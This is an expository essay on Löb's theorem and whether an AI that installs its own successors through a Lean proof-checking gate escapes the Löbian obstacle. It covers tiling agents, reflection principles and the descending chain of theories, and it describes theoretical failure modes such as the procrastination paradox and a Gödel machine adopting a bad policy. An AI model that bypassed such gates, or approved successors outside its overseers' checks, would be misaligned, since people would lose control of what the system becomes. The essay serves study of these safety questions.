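# Whether an AI using a proof assistant to vet its successors meets the Löbian obstacle

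## What are a proof assistant, a reflection principle and Löb's theorem?

The Löbian obstacle is a problem for AI systems that use mathematical proof to decide whether to change themselves. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem implies that if a set of axioms is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, nobody can use those axioms to prove that everything provable from them is true. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to an agent that acts only on proofs, and found that it could not approve a successor as strong as itself. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (Grigoryan, 2026) gives a short account.

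Unlike that agent, today's AI systems learn from data and have no axioms. When they write a mathematical proof, a separate program called a proof assistant can check it. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean. An AI that vets its own successors could leave the checking to Lean, and it is not obvious whether Löb's theorem would still be an obstacle.

### The proposal

Suppose a learned system (the parent) writes the code of a new system (the successor). It also states a safety property in Lean's formal language, for instance that the successor never writes to a file outside one directory, whatever input it receives. Then it writes a proof that the code has this property. A small program, the gate, passes the statement and the proof to Lean. If Lean accepts the proof, the gate installs the successor. If Lean rejects it, the parent stays in place and may try again. The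 result doesn't depend on how the parent found the proof.

AI systems can already write substantial proofs in a proof assistant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in September 2026. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released the next month came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Using a proof assistant to vet an AI's successors is less familiar. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes something similar, an agent that rewrites its own tools and workflow and gets credit only for proofs that Lean accepts. Those proofs solve mathematical problems, though, and don't show that the rewriting is safe.

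### What Lean checks

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a functional programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a program and a theorem about that program can sit in the same file. A very small theorem, from the official manual, looks like this:

```lean
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after. The word `example` introduces a statement without a name, `by` opens a list of instructions for building a proof, and `rfl` (for "reflexivity") is the instruction to show that both sides compute to the same thing. The manual also includes a failed attempt to prove `1 ≠ 1` with `decide`, an instruction for statements that a computation can settle. It ends in an error message that the proposition is false.

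Such instructions are called tactics. A tactic may be a long and complicated program, but nobody needs to trust it, because it only produces a proof term, which is a proof written out in full in Lean's core language. In that language every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. The kernel works out the proof term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The Lean manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the kernel as a small type checker, with other parts of Lean translating the user's shorthand into the core language. Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant, has the same separation. Its manual uses the name "de Bruijn criterion" for the principle that the trusted part should stay small, however large the rest grows.

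The parent that writes the proof doesn't have to be trusted, because a bad proof term should fail the type check whether the parent made a mistake or tried to cheat.

Even when the kernel accepts a proof, it cannot check whether the formal statement captures what people meant by "safe". Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" when recommending precautions. For serious cases it recommends a tool named comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and compares the theorem with a statement that someone wrote beforehand in a trusted file. The manual also lists what a user must still assume after these checks, starting with the soundness of Lean's logic. Löb's theorem concerns that assumption, which takes some arithmetic to state precisely.

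### How a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers

Here, a theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Lean's core language with its axioms is a far stronger theory. "T proves P" means that there is a finite list of formulas ending in P, each of which is an axiom of T or follows from earlier formulas by one of T's rules.

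PA's formulas are only about numbers. Kurt Gödel nevertheless found a way to express facts about proofs in such a language, by giving every formula a code number. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through, the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 5, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These serve as exponents on the first three primes:

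2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 2430. The same method decodes any code number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. Since 1 stands for "0" and 2 stands for the "plus one" mark, the expression is 0′, the formal name of the number one.

A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code number too. A computer can test whether x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y, just as it can test whether one number divides another, and a formula of arithmetic expresses this relation between x and y. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of that formula gives the provability predicate. Below, □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P in T".

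A proof assistant's kernel can check a given proof mechanically. Deciding whether □P holds, meaning whether P has a proof, is harder because it may require searching through infinitely many candidate proofs. For theories like PA, no program can decide this correctly for every P.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Let P be the sentence "the successor never writes outside its directory". P is a claim about the successor, while □P is a claim about T, that it proves P. "Whatever T proves is true" is a claim about all of T's theorems, most of which have nothing to do with the successor.

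Either of these claims can be true while the other is false. Goodstein's theorem, which states that number sequences of a certain kind always end at 0, is true, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. So if T is PA and P is Goodstein's theorem, P is true and □P is false. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so for such a theory □(0 = 1) is true even though 0 = 1 is false.

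A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In the language of arithmetic this is written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and it is sound for a class of statements if everything it proves in that class is true. A consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic never proves a false statement of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is mechanical. If such a statement were false, some number would fail the test, and even a weak theory of arithmetic could verify the failure by calculation and so prove the statement's negation. "The successor never writes outside its directory" can take this form, with the test running over finite stretches of the successor's operation. Consistency gives no such guarantee for statements that something exists.

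How might T's own language express that T is sound? One sentence will not do it. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of a consistent theory of arithmetic can define truth for that whole language, so "every sentence that T proves is true" has no direct translation. Logicians use a separate sentence for each P instead:

□P → P

with the arrow read as "if … then". This is a reflection principle, and *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) calls it local because it concerns a single proposition. The uniform version takes a formula φ(x) with a gap for a number and covers all the numerical instances together:

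for all x, □φ(x) → φ(x)

where □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence obtained by writing the numeral for x into the gap. A safety property is usually a claim about every action or every input, so the uniform version is often the relevant one.

People use reflection without noticing when they read that Lean has accepted a proof of P and conclude that P is true. Lean's acceptance is evidence for □P, the statement that Lean's theory proves P. Inferring P from □P takes some confidence in the theory.

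### Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This result, his second incompleteness theorem, is better known than Löb's theorem, but Löb's is more general. If T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem began as an answer to Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. The theorem shows that it is, because the equivalence includes □P → P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* says that Löb credited the theorem's general form to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

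The proof needs three properties of the provability predicate, which hold for any sentences P and Q:

- D1. If T proves P, then T proves □P. (A proof of P has some particular code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number does the job.)
- D2. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). (Joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.)
- D3. T proves □P → □□P. (This is D1 again, now as a theorem inside T.)

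The proof of Löb's theorem also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which says that for any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that T proves that B holds exactly when C holds of B's code number. Here C(x) is "if the sentence with code x is provable in T, then P".

Now assume that T proves □P → P. Every line below is a theorem of T. The steps follow the sketch in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, in slightly more detail.

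1. B ↔ (□B → P), by the diagonal lemma. (The double arrow means "exactly when".)
2. B → (□B → P), which is half of line 1.
3. □(B → (□B → P)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □B → □(□B → P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□B → P) → (□□B → □P), by D2.
6. □B → (□□B → □P), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → □□B, by D3.
8. □B → □P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □B → P, from line 8 and the assumption □P → P.
10. B, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
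11. □B, from line 10 by D1.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

Line 9 is the only step that uses the assumption, which lets T pass from □P to P. The earlier lines hold for any P, and the later ones use the sentence B to derive P. The argument doesn't depend on what P is about or whether it is true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. Saying that a claim implies a falsehood is a way of denying it, so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

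Gödel's theorem also shows that a consistent theory need not be sound. Suppose PA is consistent, and add to it the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The new theory is consistent, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But it proves a false statement, that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

Uniform reflection fails in a way that matters for claims about every action. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers the formula A(g), "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If T is consistent, it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, each by a finite check. T also proves that, for every g, it proves A(g). If g codes no such proof, a calculation confirms this. If g does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). But T cannot prove "for all g, A(g)", because that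 statement asserts T's own consistency. T therefore proves the local reflection principle for each instance of A but does not prove the uniform one.

### What the theorem leaves open

If T proves P, it also trivially proves □P → P. Löb's theorem is therefore no obstacle when the parent can prove a safety property directly from the successor's code. It matters when the safety argument relies on some other proof, not yet written, being correct.

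A theory can also prove reflection for a weaker theory. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves every reflection principle for PA, because ZFC can define the set of natural numbers and truth for arithmetical sentences. Adding reflection for T to T as new axioms gives a stronger theory, T⁺. T⁺ proves reflection for T, but by Löb's theorem it does not prove reflection for itself.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a different provability predicate, which counts a proof of P only if no proof of not-P has a smaller code. In a consistent theory, this predicate picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. T also proves that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense. But Rosser's predicate lacks some of the properties D1 to D3, and T cannot prove that the two predicates always agree without assuming its own consistency, so an AI cannot rely on Rosser's predicate to avoid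 the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem also doesn't cast doubt on any particular theory. Nearly every logician considers PA sound, and *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) notes that all of PA's local reflection principles are true of the natural numbers, even though PA fails to prove some of them. The paper also considers reflection for explicit proofs, where PA proves "if u codes a proof of P in PA, then P" for each particular number u. If u does code such a proof, PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If u does not, PA can establish that by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But unless PA already proves P, it cannot prove the single statement that covers every u at once.

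## Why can a proof-based agent not approve a successor as strong as itself?

The agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that whatever they establish is true. Their paper is about "tiling", in which an agent approves a successor of the same design and strength, which approves another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

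Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains why the agent relies on proof rather than testing. A self-improving system may change itself many times. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, a thousand changes would carry a total risk of about 63%. Statistical tests leave some such risk each time, but a proof from true axioms doesn't, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. An error in the axioms could still be fatal, but that risk doesn't grow with the number of changes.

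### The argument step by step

The parent reasons in a theory T, such as ZFC. It acts only after proving in T that the outcome will be acceptable, meaning that either its goal is achieved or nothing important changes. One possible action is to build a successor that has the same goal and follows the same rule with the same theory, though it may find proofs much faster.

Below, Built stands for "the parent builds the successor", Do(b) for "the successor takes action b", and G for "the outcome is acceptable". As before, □ means "T proves". By its own rule, the parent may build the successor only if T proves Built → G. The natural argument for this has five lines:

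1. Built → for all b, Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G). (The successor acts only on proof.)
2. For all b, □(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G). (If T proves that an action is acceptable, it is. This is the step that needs reflection.)
3. Built → for all b, Do(b) → G. (This follows from lines 1 and 2.)
4. Built → (if the successor takes no action, then G). (An idle successor changes nothing important.)
5. Built → G. (This follows from lines 3 and 4.)

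The parent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. For example, the code might send a command to the motors only after a subroutine has checked a proof. Line 4 is a similar fact about what the successor does when it finds no proof. Neither line requires the parent to accept the conclusion of any proof the successor might find.

Line 2 does require this. It is the uniform reflection principle for T, applied to the formula Do(b) → G, and it lets the parent infer "this action is acceptable" from "the successor proved that this action is acceptable". If T proved line 2, it would also prove the instance for each action b, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove Do(b) → G for every b. The successor could therefore find a proof that any action is acceptable, including erasing its own disk.

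The successor may have nothing wrong with it. A mathematician who considers T sound can go through the five lines and conclude that building the successor is acceptable. The parent cannot reach that conclusion, even though it acts on T's theorems, because its rule allows it to use only what T proves, and T does not prove line 2.

### A version with an untrusted component

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle again for an agent that looks more like an AI with a proof assistant. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, called the fallback. A clever but not fully trustworthy suggester proposes an action, along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility (its value averaged over the possible outcomes) is at least as high as the fallback's. A verifier checks the proof, and the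 agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

Suppose this agent considers rewriting itself into a successor with a new suggester, a new fallback and a theory T′, and can already prove that the new fallback would do at least as well as the old one. It still has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the new fallback. The agent can prove from the successor's code that, whatever the successor observes, it will take either the new fallback or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. In the second case, the agent needs reflection for T′, the principle that whatever T′ proves is true, to conclude that the action really is at least as good.

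If the successor's theory T′ is the same as the agent's theory T, Löb's theorem applies. T would have to prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. When both theories are ZFC, the agent lacks the reflection principle and cannot approve even a minor, obviously safe rewrite.

A theory can extend ZFC and include reflection for itself as an axiom, but such a theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is fine, so the button will get pressed. It therefore waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses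 the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete the reasoning, so it presses the button. The lack of a reflection principle therefore blocks this bad argument as well as good ones.

Fallenstein and Soares also apply their analysis to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of another one that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than waiting. If its theory were inconsistent, its future self might find a "proof" in favor of the best possible policy and adopt it, and the machine cannot rule this out.

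### Why the parent cannot check the proofs beforehand

The parent has to decide whether to build the successor before the successor's proofs exist, so it cannot check them one at a time. If it could, it would not need a reflection principle, because a proof of Do(b) → G for a particular action b is a proof in T, which the parent could use as its own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind this research, published a report on the problem by Fallenstein and Soares. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes it. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would be as smart as the successor, so an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasized how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter-than-human agent would do.

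Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare a military drone with an AI general. Existing program verification methods could ensure that the drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to run an entire war and will devise strategies that nobody had thought of when it was approved, so its parent agent cannot check its decisions beforehand.

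The derivation above reflects this restriction. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that the successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, such as "for all b". Even PA has reflection for one explicit proof at a time, but that is therefore not enough, because the parent doesn't yet know which proofs will matter.

The parent could try running the successor's program first to see what it does, but the parent would have to do all of the program's work and know its inputs in advance. Someone predicting a chess program's moves by hand has the same two problems, since they must work through the program's calculations and know the opponent's moves. Even a successor no smarter than the parent will receive inputs the parent has not seen, and which proofs it looks for may depend on those inputs.

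### The descending chain of theories

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T⁺, which is T with uniform reflection for T added. If the parent uses T+1 and the successor uses T, the parent has line 2 of the argument as an axiom, and the other lines follow as before. But the successor has only T, so it cannot approve a successor of its own that also uses T.

A parent that wants more generations can start with a stronger theory:

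T+0 = T

T+(n+1) = T+n together with uniform reflection for T+n

Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as the lowest theory. An agent that starts seven theories above ZFC can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches ZFC. They note that all these theories are consistent if there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC, so there is no particular reason to distrust them.

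Starting above all the finite levels still allows only finitely many generations. Ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite, and the ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The theory T+ω has all the axioms of every T+n, where n is finite. A parent using T+ω can approve a successor using T+n for any n, such as a million or a billion. But it has to pick some n, and after that only n more generations are possible.

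The parent can't avoid this by leaving n unspecified. T+ω proves reflection for each T+n separately, but it can't prove in a single statement that reflection holds for all of them. Any proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T+n. If T+ω proved the single statement, it would therefore also prove reflection for itself, which Löb's theorem rules out.

Starting at a higher level allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. A parent using T+(ω+2) could have successors at levels ω+1, ω, 1000, 999 and so on down to 0, which makes 1,003 successors. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so even a larger infinite ordinal would not make the chain endless.

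Each successor in the chain also has weaker mathematics than its parent, which Goodstein's theorem can illustrate. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The result is then written in powers of 3, and the next step replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1. The process continues, with the base increasing by 1 each time. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence grows for a very long time before it comes back down to 0, and the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

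For each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, but it doesn't prove the general theorem that this happens for every starting number. PA+1 does, because PA proves that a PA proof exists for each starting number, and reflection for PA turns this into the general theorem.

For example, a program might have a loop that stops when the Goodstein sequence of its input reaches 0. A parent using PA+1 can prove that the loop stops on every input. Its successor, using PA, can prove that it stops on any given input, but not that it stops on all of them. Few useful programs are like this, and a chain of successors that starts far above PA would at first lose only more exotic theorems. Still, the agent would lose some mathematical strength with every rewrite, even one meant to make it more capable.

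### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim

In a footnote to their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they did not think the difficulty would block AI. The paper also includes partial ways round the obstacle, including one they call parametric polymorphism. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who cannot give it is confused about chess. He added that nobody could be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

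One commenter on the post doubted that the model was relevant, since a self-improving AI might equally well resemble a chess program that adjusts its weights based on which games it wins, or even the Chinese economy. The commenter thought work on any one such model was unlikely to matter. The reply was that a first formal attempt is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do.

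Fallenstein and Soares have a more specific reason for studying proofs. They agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But source code is well suited to it, and they expect a self-improving AI to use some kind of formal logic when it wants very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. An AI that submits proofs about its successors to Lean would be doing this. Whether it also meets the Löbian obstacle depends on how much it has in common with the agent of 2013. The derivation relies on four features of that agent:

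- The parent approves a successor only if its theory proves that the successor is acceptable. A parent that could act on strong evidence short of proof would not need its theory to prove line 2. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.
- The successor also acts on proofs, and the parent's case for it relies on their conclusions being true. If the code alone shows that every action the successor can take is acceptable, the parent can prove line 3 directly and doesn't need lines 1 and 2.
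- The successor's theory is the same as the parent's, or at least as strong. If the parent's theory proves reflection for the successor's, as T+1 does for T, the argument goes through.
- The parent gives its approval in advance, without knowing which actions and proofs will come up. If the successor had to submit each action with its proof before acting, the parent could check the proofs individually.

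## Does a fixed external checker avoid the obstacle?

A parent that relies on Lean only has to check that Lean has accepted a proof, whereas the 2013 agent had to prove in its own theory that the outcome would be acceptable. This difference matters even when there is only one proof and no successor.

### Acting on a report that a proof exists

Weaver imagines a machine that reasons in a theory T and may take a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save effort, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T and alerts it when it finds a proof of A. When the alert arrives, the machine can conclude that T proves A (written □A), because it knows how the assistant works. But the machine needs A itself before it may act, and inferring A from □A requires the reflection principle □A → A, which T cannot prove unless it already proves A. The machine therefore has to fetch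 the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Weaver calls this the problem of naturalistic trust.

A related problem, reflective trust, arises without a proof assistant. T's proof of A may be astronomically long, even though the machine can find a short argument that the proof exists and even an algorithm that would write it out. The machine then knows it could prove A given enough time, but it still cannot act.

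A parent that uses Lean could receive any of three things about a safety property P. In this table, T is Lean's theory, and the parent also reasons in T.

| What the parent receives | What this establishes | What it still needs to conclude P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full proof of P, which it checks itself | P | Nothing |
| A report that Lean accepted a proof of P | □P, if Lean works correctly | Reflection for P |
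| A short argument that a proof of P exists | □P | Reflection for P |

If the report includes the proof, the parent can check it and conclude P. The report alone establishes only that P is provable (□P), even if Lean's kernel has no bugs.

The gate's code installs the successor if Lean accepts the proof, and it does this without having to conclude P. Löb's theorem only limits what T can prove, so it doesn't stop a program from following such a rule. Similarly, a bank's software can release a payment when a digital signature checks out, without containing a proof that the signature scheme is secure. The people who wrote the gate's rule trust it because they believe that Lean's theory is sound.

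Weaver considers the same remedy for his machine. If A would permit an action, the programmers can let □A permit it too. The machine can then act when the assistant alerts it to a proof, or when it has its own short argument that a proof exists.

### Two cases that the remedy does not cover

Suppose the action requires a general statement, "for all n, A(n)". The machine might prove that, for every n, T proves A(n). The remedy lets it act if T proves the general statement, but the machine has only shown that T proves each instance. If A(n) is the earlier formula "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T", more computing time would not help, because a consistent T cannot prove the general statement. Weaver calls this the problem of reflectively coherent trust.

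In the other case, disjunctive trust, the machine proves "A or □A". A proof of either half would permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one. For example, let A be "T is consistent". T proves "A or □A" because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including A. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T doesn't prove A. □A would imply that T is inconsistent, so a sound T doesn't prove it either. Letting proofs of □□A, □□□A and so on permit the action doesn't help, because a sound T proves none of these.

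Weaver also rejects the more drastic remedy of ignoring every provability symbol when deciding whether a sentence permits an action. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Ignoring the provability symbols turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent. Adding a truth predicate to T doesn't solve the problem either. The theory would be inconsistent if the predicate applied to every sentence, including those that use it, while a restricted predicate would leave the machine unable to trust proofs that use it. Weaver's own solution uses a separate predicate for what a reasoner is justified in asserting.

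In a gate that uses Lean, these two cases may block some good successors, but they don't let bad ones through. The gate requires a proof of one exact statement. If the parent can prove only that every instance has a proof, or only "A or □A", the gate rejects the successor. The parent then has to find another proof or write a different successor.

### Successors whose safety doesn't depend on further proofs

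A parent can verify many successors without a reflection principle. Suppose a successor has no prover or gate and must never write outside one directory. The parent can prove that it never does by using an invariant. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an invariant as a property of a program's states that holds at the start, survives every step, and excludes a violation. The invariant could be that every queued write has a destination inside the directory. The parent proves that the queue starts empty, that the only function that adds to it refuses other destinations, and that the program writes to disk only from the queue. It follows by induction on the number of steps that no run writes outside the directory, so the parent doesn't have to predict any particular run.

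The successor may contain a large neural network. The proof is about the function that guards the queue, so it holds whatever the network outputs. The successor may even contain a theorem prover, as long as the successor's safety does not depend on the prover's conclusions being true. For example, the parent could approve a program that proves theorems and writes them to a file in the right directory.

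No program can decide for every program whether it is safe, but Kang and Kim point out that a particular program can still be proved safe. The parent writes the successor, so it can choose a design that is easy to verify. It could sort all possible situations into a finite number of groups and, for each group, list every group the program might move to next, including any it is unsure about. Checking that the program can never reach a dangerous group is then a finite task. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in T, so the parent can't use them.

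The successor also needs a gate, because without one it cannot safely install a successor of its own, and the line of improvements stops.

### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. (HOL, or higher-order logic, is the theory behind the proof assistant HOL4.) The simplest safeguard they describe requires each update to come with a proof that the new version is safe until it next invokes the replacement mechanism. The system must also check that the new version's replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, is either unchanged or missing. This second check requires no logic beyond comparing the two versions' code.

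In the example below, the replacement mechanism is a gate that uses Lean. Let Safe(V) be the claim that, until version V hands over to a new version through the gate, V does not overwrite the protected file, alter the gate, or start a new version in any other way. The conditions about the gate are necessary because an exact copy of the gate is useless if the rest of the program can bypass it. Kang and Kim make the same point about security monitors, which can block only what passes through them.

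People write version 1, prove that it satisfies Safe, and install it with the gate. Version 1 runs a learned system, the parent, which writes the updates.

**Version 2.** To speed up the disk, the parent writes an update that collects writes in memory and carries them out in batches. It proves Safe for the new version using the invariant that no write in the batch targets the protected file. The gate derives the statement to be proved from the new version's code, so the parent can't submit a proof of something easier. Lean accepts the proof, the code comparison confirms that the gate is unchanged, and version 2 takes over. The proof covers version 2 only until it hands over, so it doesn't need to address version 3 or any proof about version 3.

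For version 3, the parent writes a routine that moves files to close gaps on the disk. In the first draft, the routine can copy another file onto the blocks that hold the protected one. The parent finds no proof of Safe, so version 2 stays in place. A second draft skips those blocks, and the gate installs it. Later the parent writes a version with a faster proof checker. The gate rejects this version because the code comparison fails, even if the new checker is correct.

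In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) quotes a reviewer who noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their approach on a self-updating program. The reviewer also thought they had not built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such a program would seem to need. Soares agreed with this overview and added that the follow-up project had been slow because HOL itself needed more development.

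Newer AI systems use fixed checkers for narrower purposes. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* describes a fixed program that sits outside the code the agent may rewrite. This program checks every proof again and rejects commands that could let the agent substitute an unrelated theorem. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which agents write new tools for themselves, and Lean's type checker helps ensure that a tool has no more authority than the agent that wrote it.

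### Proving from outside that every version is safe

Fallenstein and Kumar's safeguard works for any number of versions, and someone outside the system can prove this by induction:

1. Version 1 satisfies Safe and contains the gate.
2. Suppose that version n satisfies Safe and contains the gate, and that it hands over to version n + 1. It must do so through the gate, because Safe excludes every other route.
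3. The gate therefore found an exact copy of itself in version n + 1, and Lean accepted a proof that version n + 1 satisfies Safe.
4. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so T proves that version n + 1 satisfies Safe.
5. If T proves that a version satisfies Safe, then it does. So version n + 1 satisfies Safe and contains the gate.
6. By induction, the same is true of every version.

(If a version has no gate, Safe forbids it to hand over at all, and the line ends with it.)

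Step 5 uses a reflection principle, as the 2013 argument did. Here, though, the person outside uses it and may assume more than T can prove. The versions do not have to prove step 5, so Löb's theorem does not stop the gate from installing them.

The induction assumes that version 1 is safe, that Lean accepts only valid proofs, and that whatever T proves about safety is true. Kang and Kim add that any safety proof needs a formal definition that expresses what people mean by safety and a mathematical model that matches the machine. For example, if the disk's built-in controller moved data in ways the model left out, the file could be lost even though every proof was correct.

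These assumptions are the same for the millionth version as for the second. Fallenstein and Kumar note that people need to establish the soundness of the checker and the reflection principle only once, so the risk that one of the assumptions is false doesn't build up with each update. Every gate also uses T, so the mathematics doesn't get weaker with each version the way it did in the descending chain of theories.

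### Why consistency is enough

Step 5 may seem to require that T is sound. For a claim like Safe, it is enough that T is consistent. Kang and Kim write safety in this form:

Safe(V): for all x and s, not Viol(V, x, s)

Viol(V, x, s) means that V, running on input x, has broken the rules within s steps. Anyone can check this for a particular x and s by running V on x for s steps. Logicians call such a claim Π₁, which explains the title of Kang and Kim's paper.

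Safe therefore has the form "every number passes this test", and a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic never proves a false claim of that form. For example, if version 2 would overwrite the file at step 1,482 on some input, T could prove this by computing the run up to that step. If T also proved Safe for version 2, T would be inconsistent.

The whole line of versions therefore depends on one logical assumption, that T is consistent. If T is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that T can't prove it. Kang and Kim still consider the exchange worthwhile. Each new program brings a new safety claim, but every proof in T relies on the same consistency claim, which people can study on its own.

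Consistency is not enough for other requirements, such as "the system eventually answers every request". No finite run can refute this claim, because an answer might still come later. A consistent theory can prove a claim of this kind even when it is false. For example, the earlier theory, PA plus "PA is inconsistent", proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one, although the search never ends. A gate using this theory could approve a successor that answers requests only after the search ends, and so never answers any.

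Adding a deadline to the requirement solves the problem. If the claim "the system answers every request within a billion steps" is false, a finite computation can show that it is false, so the proof system's consistency is again enough to guarantee that the claim is true if proved. The gate's designer could therefore include time limits in requirements wherever possible.

### When the parent has to approve the whole line

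The obstacle returns if the gate requires a stronger proof. Suppose it requires a proof in T that neither the new version nor any later one will ever overwrite the file. Call this claim Line(V). The parent could try to do the induction inside T. It can prove that the gate works as described and that the checker accepts only valid proofs in T, since these are facts about their code, but it cannot prove step 5.

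A single bad program is enough to show this. Let Bad be a version that contains the correct gate but overwrites the file at its first step. T proves by a one-step calculation that Bad does not satisfy Safe. Suppose T also proved step 5 for Bad, "if T proves Safe(Bad), then Safe(Bad)". T would then prove that it does not prove Safe(Bad). Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would thereby prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot do this.

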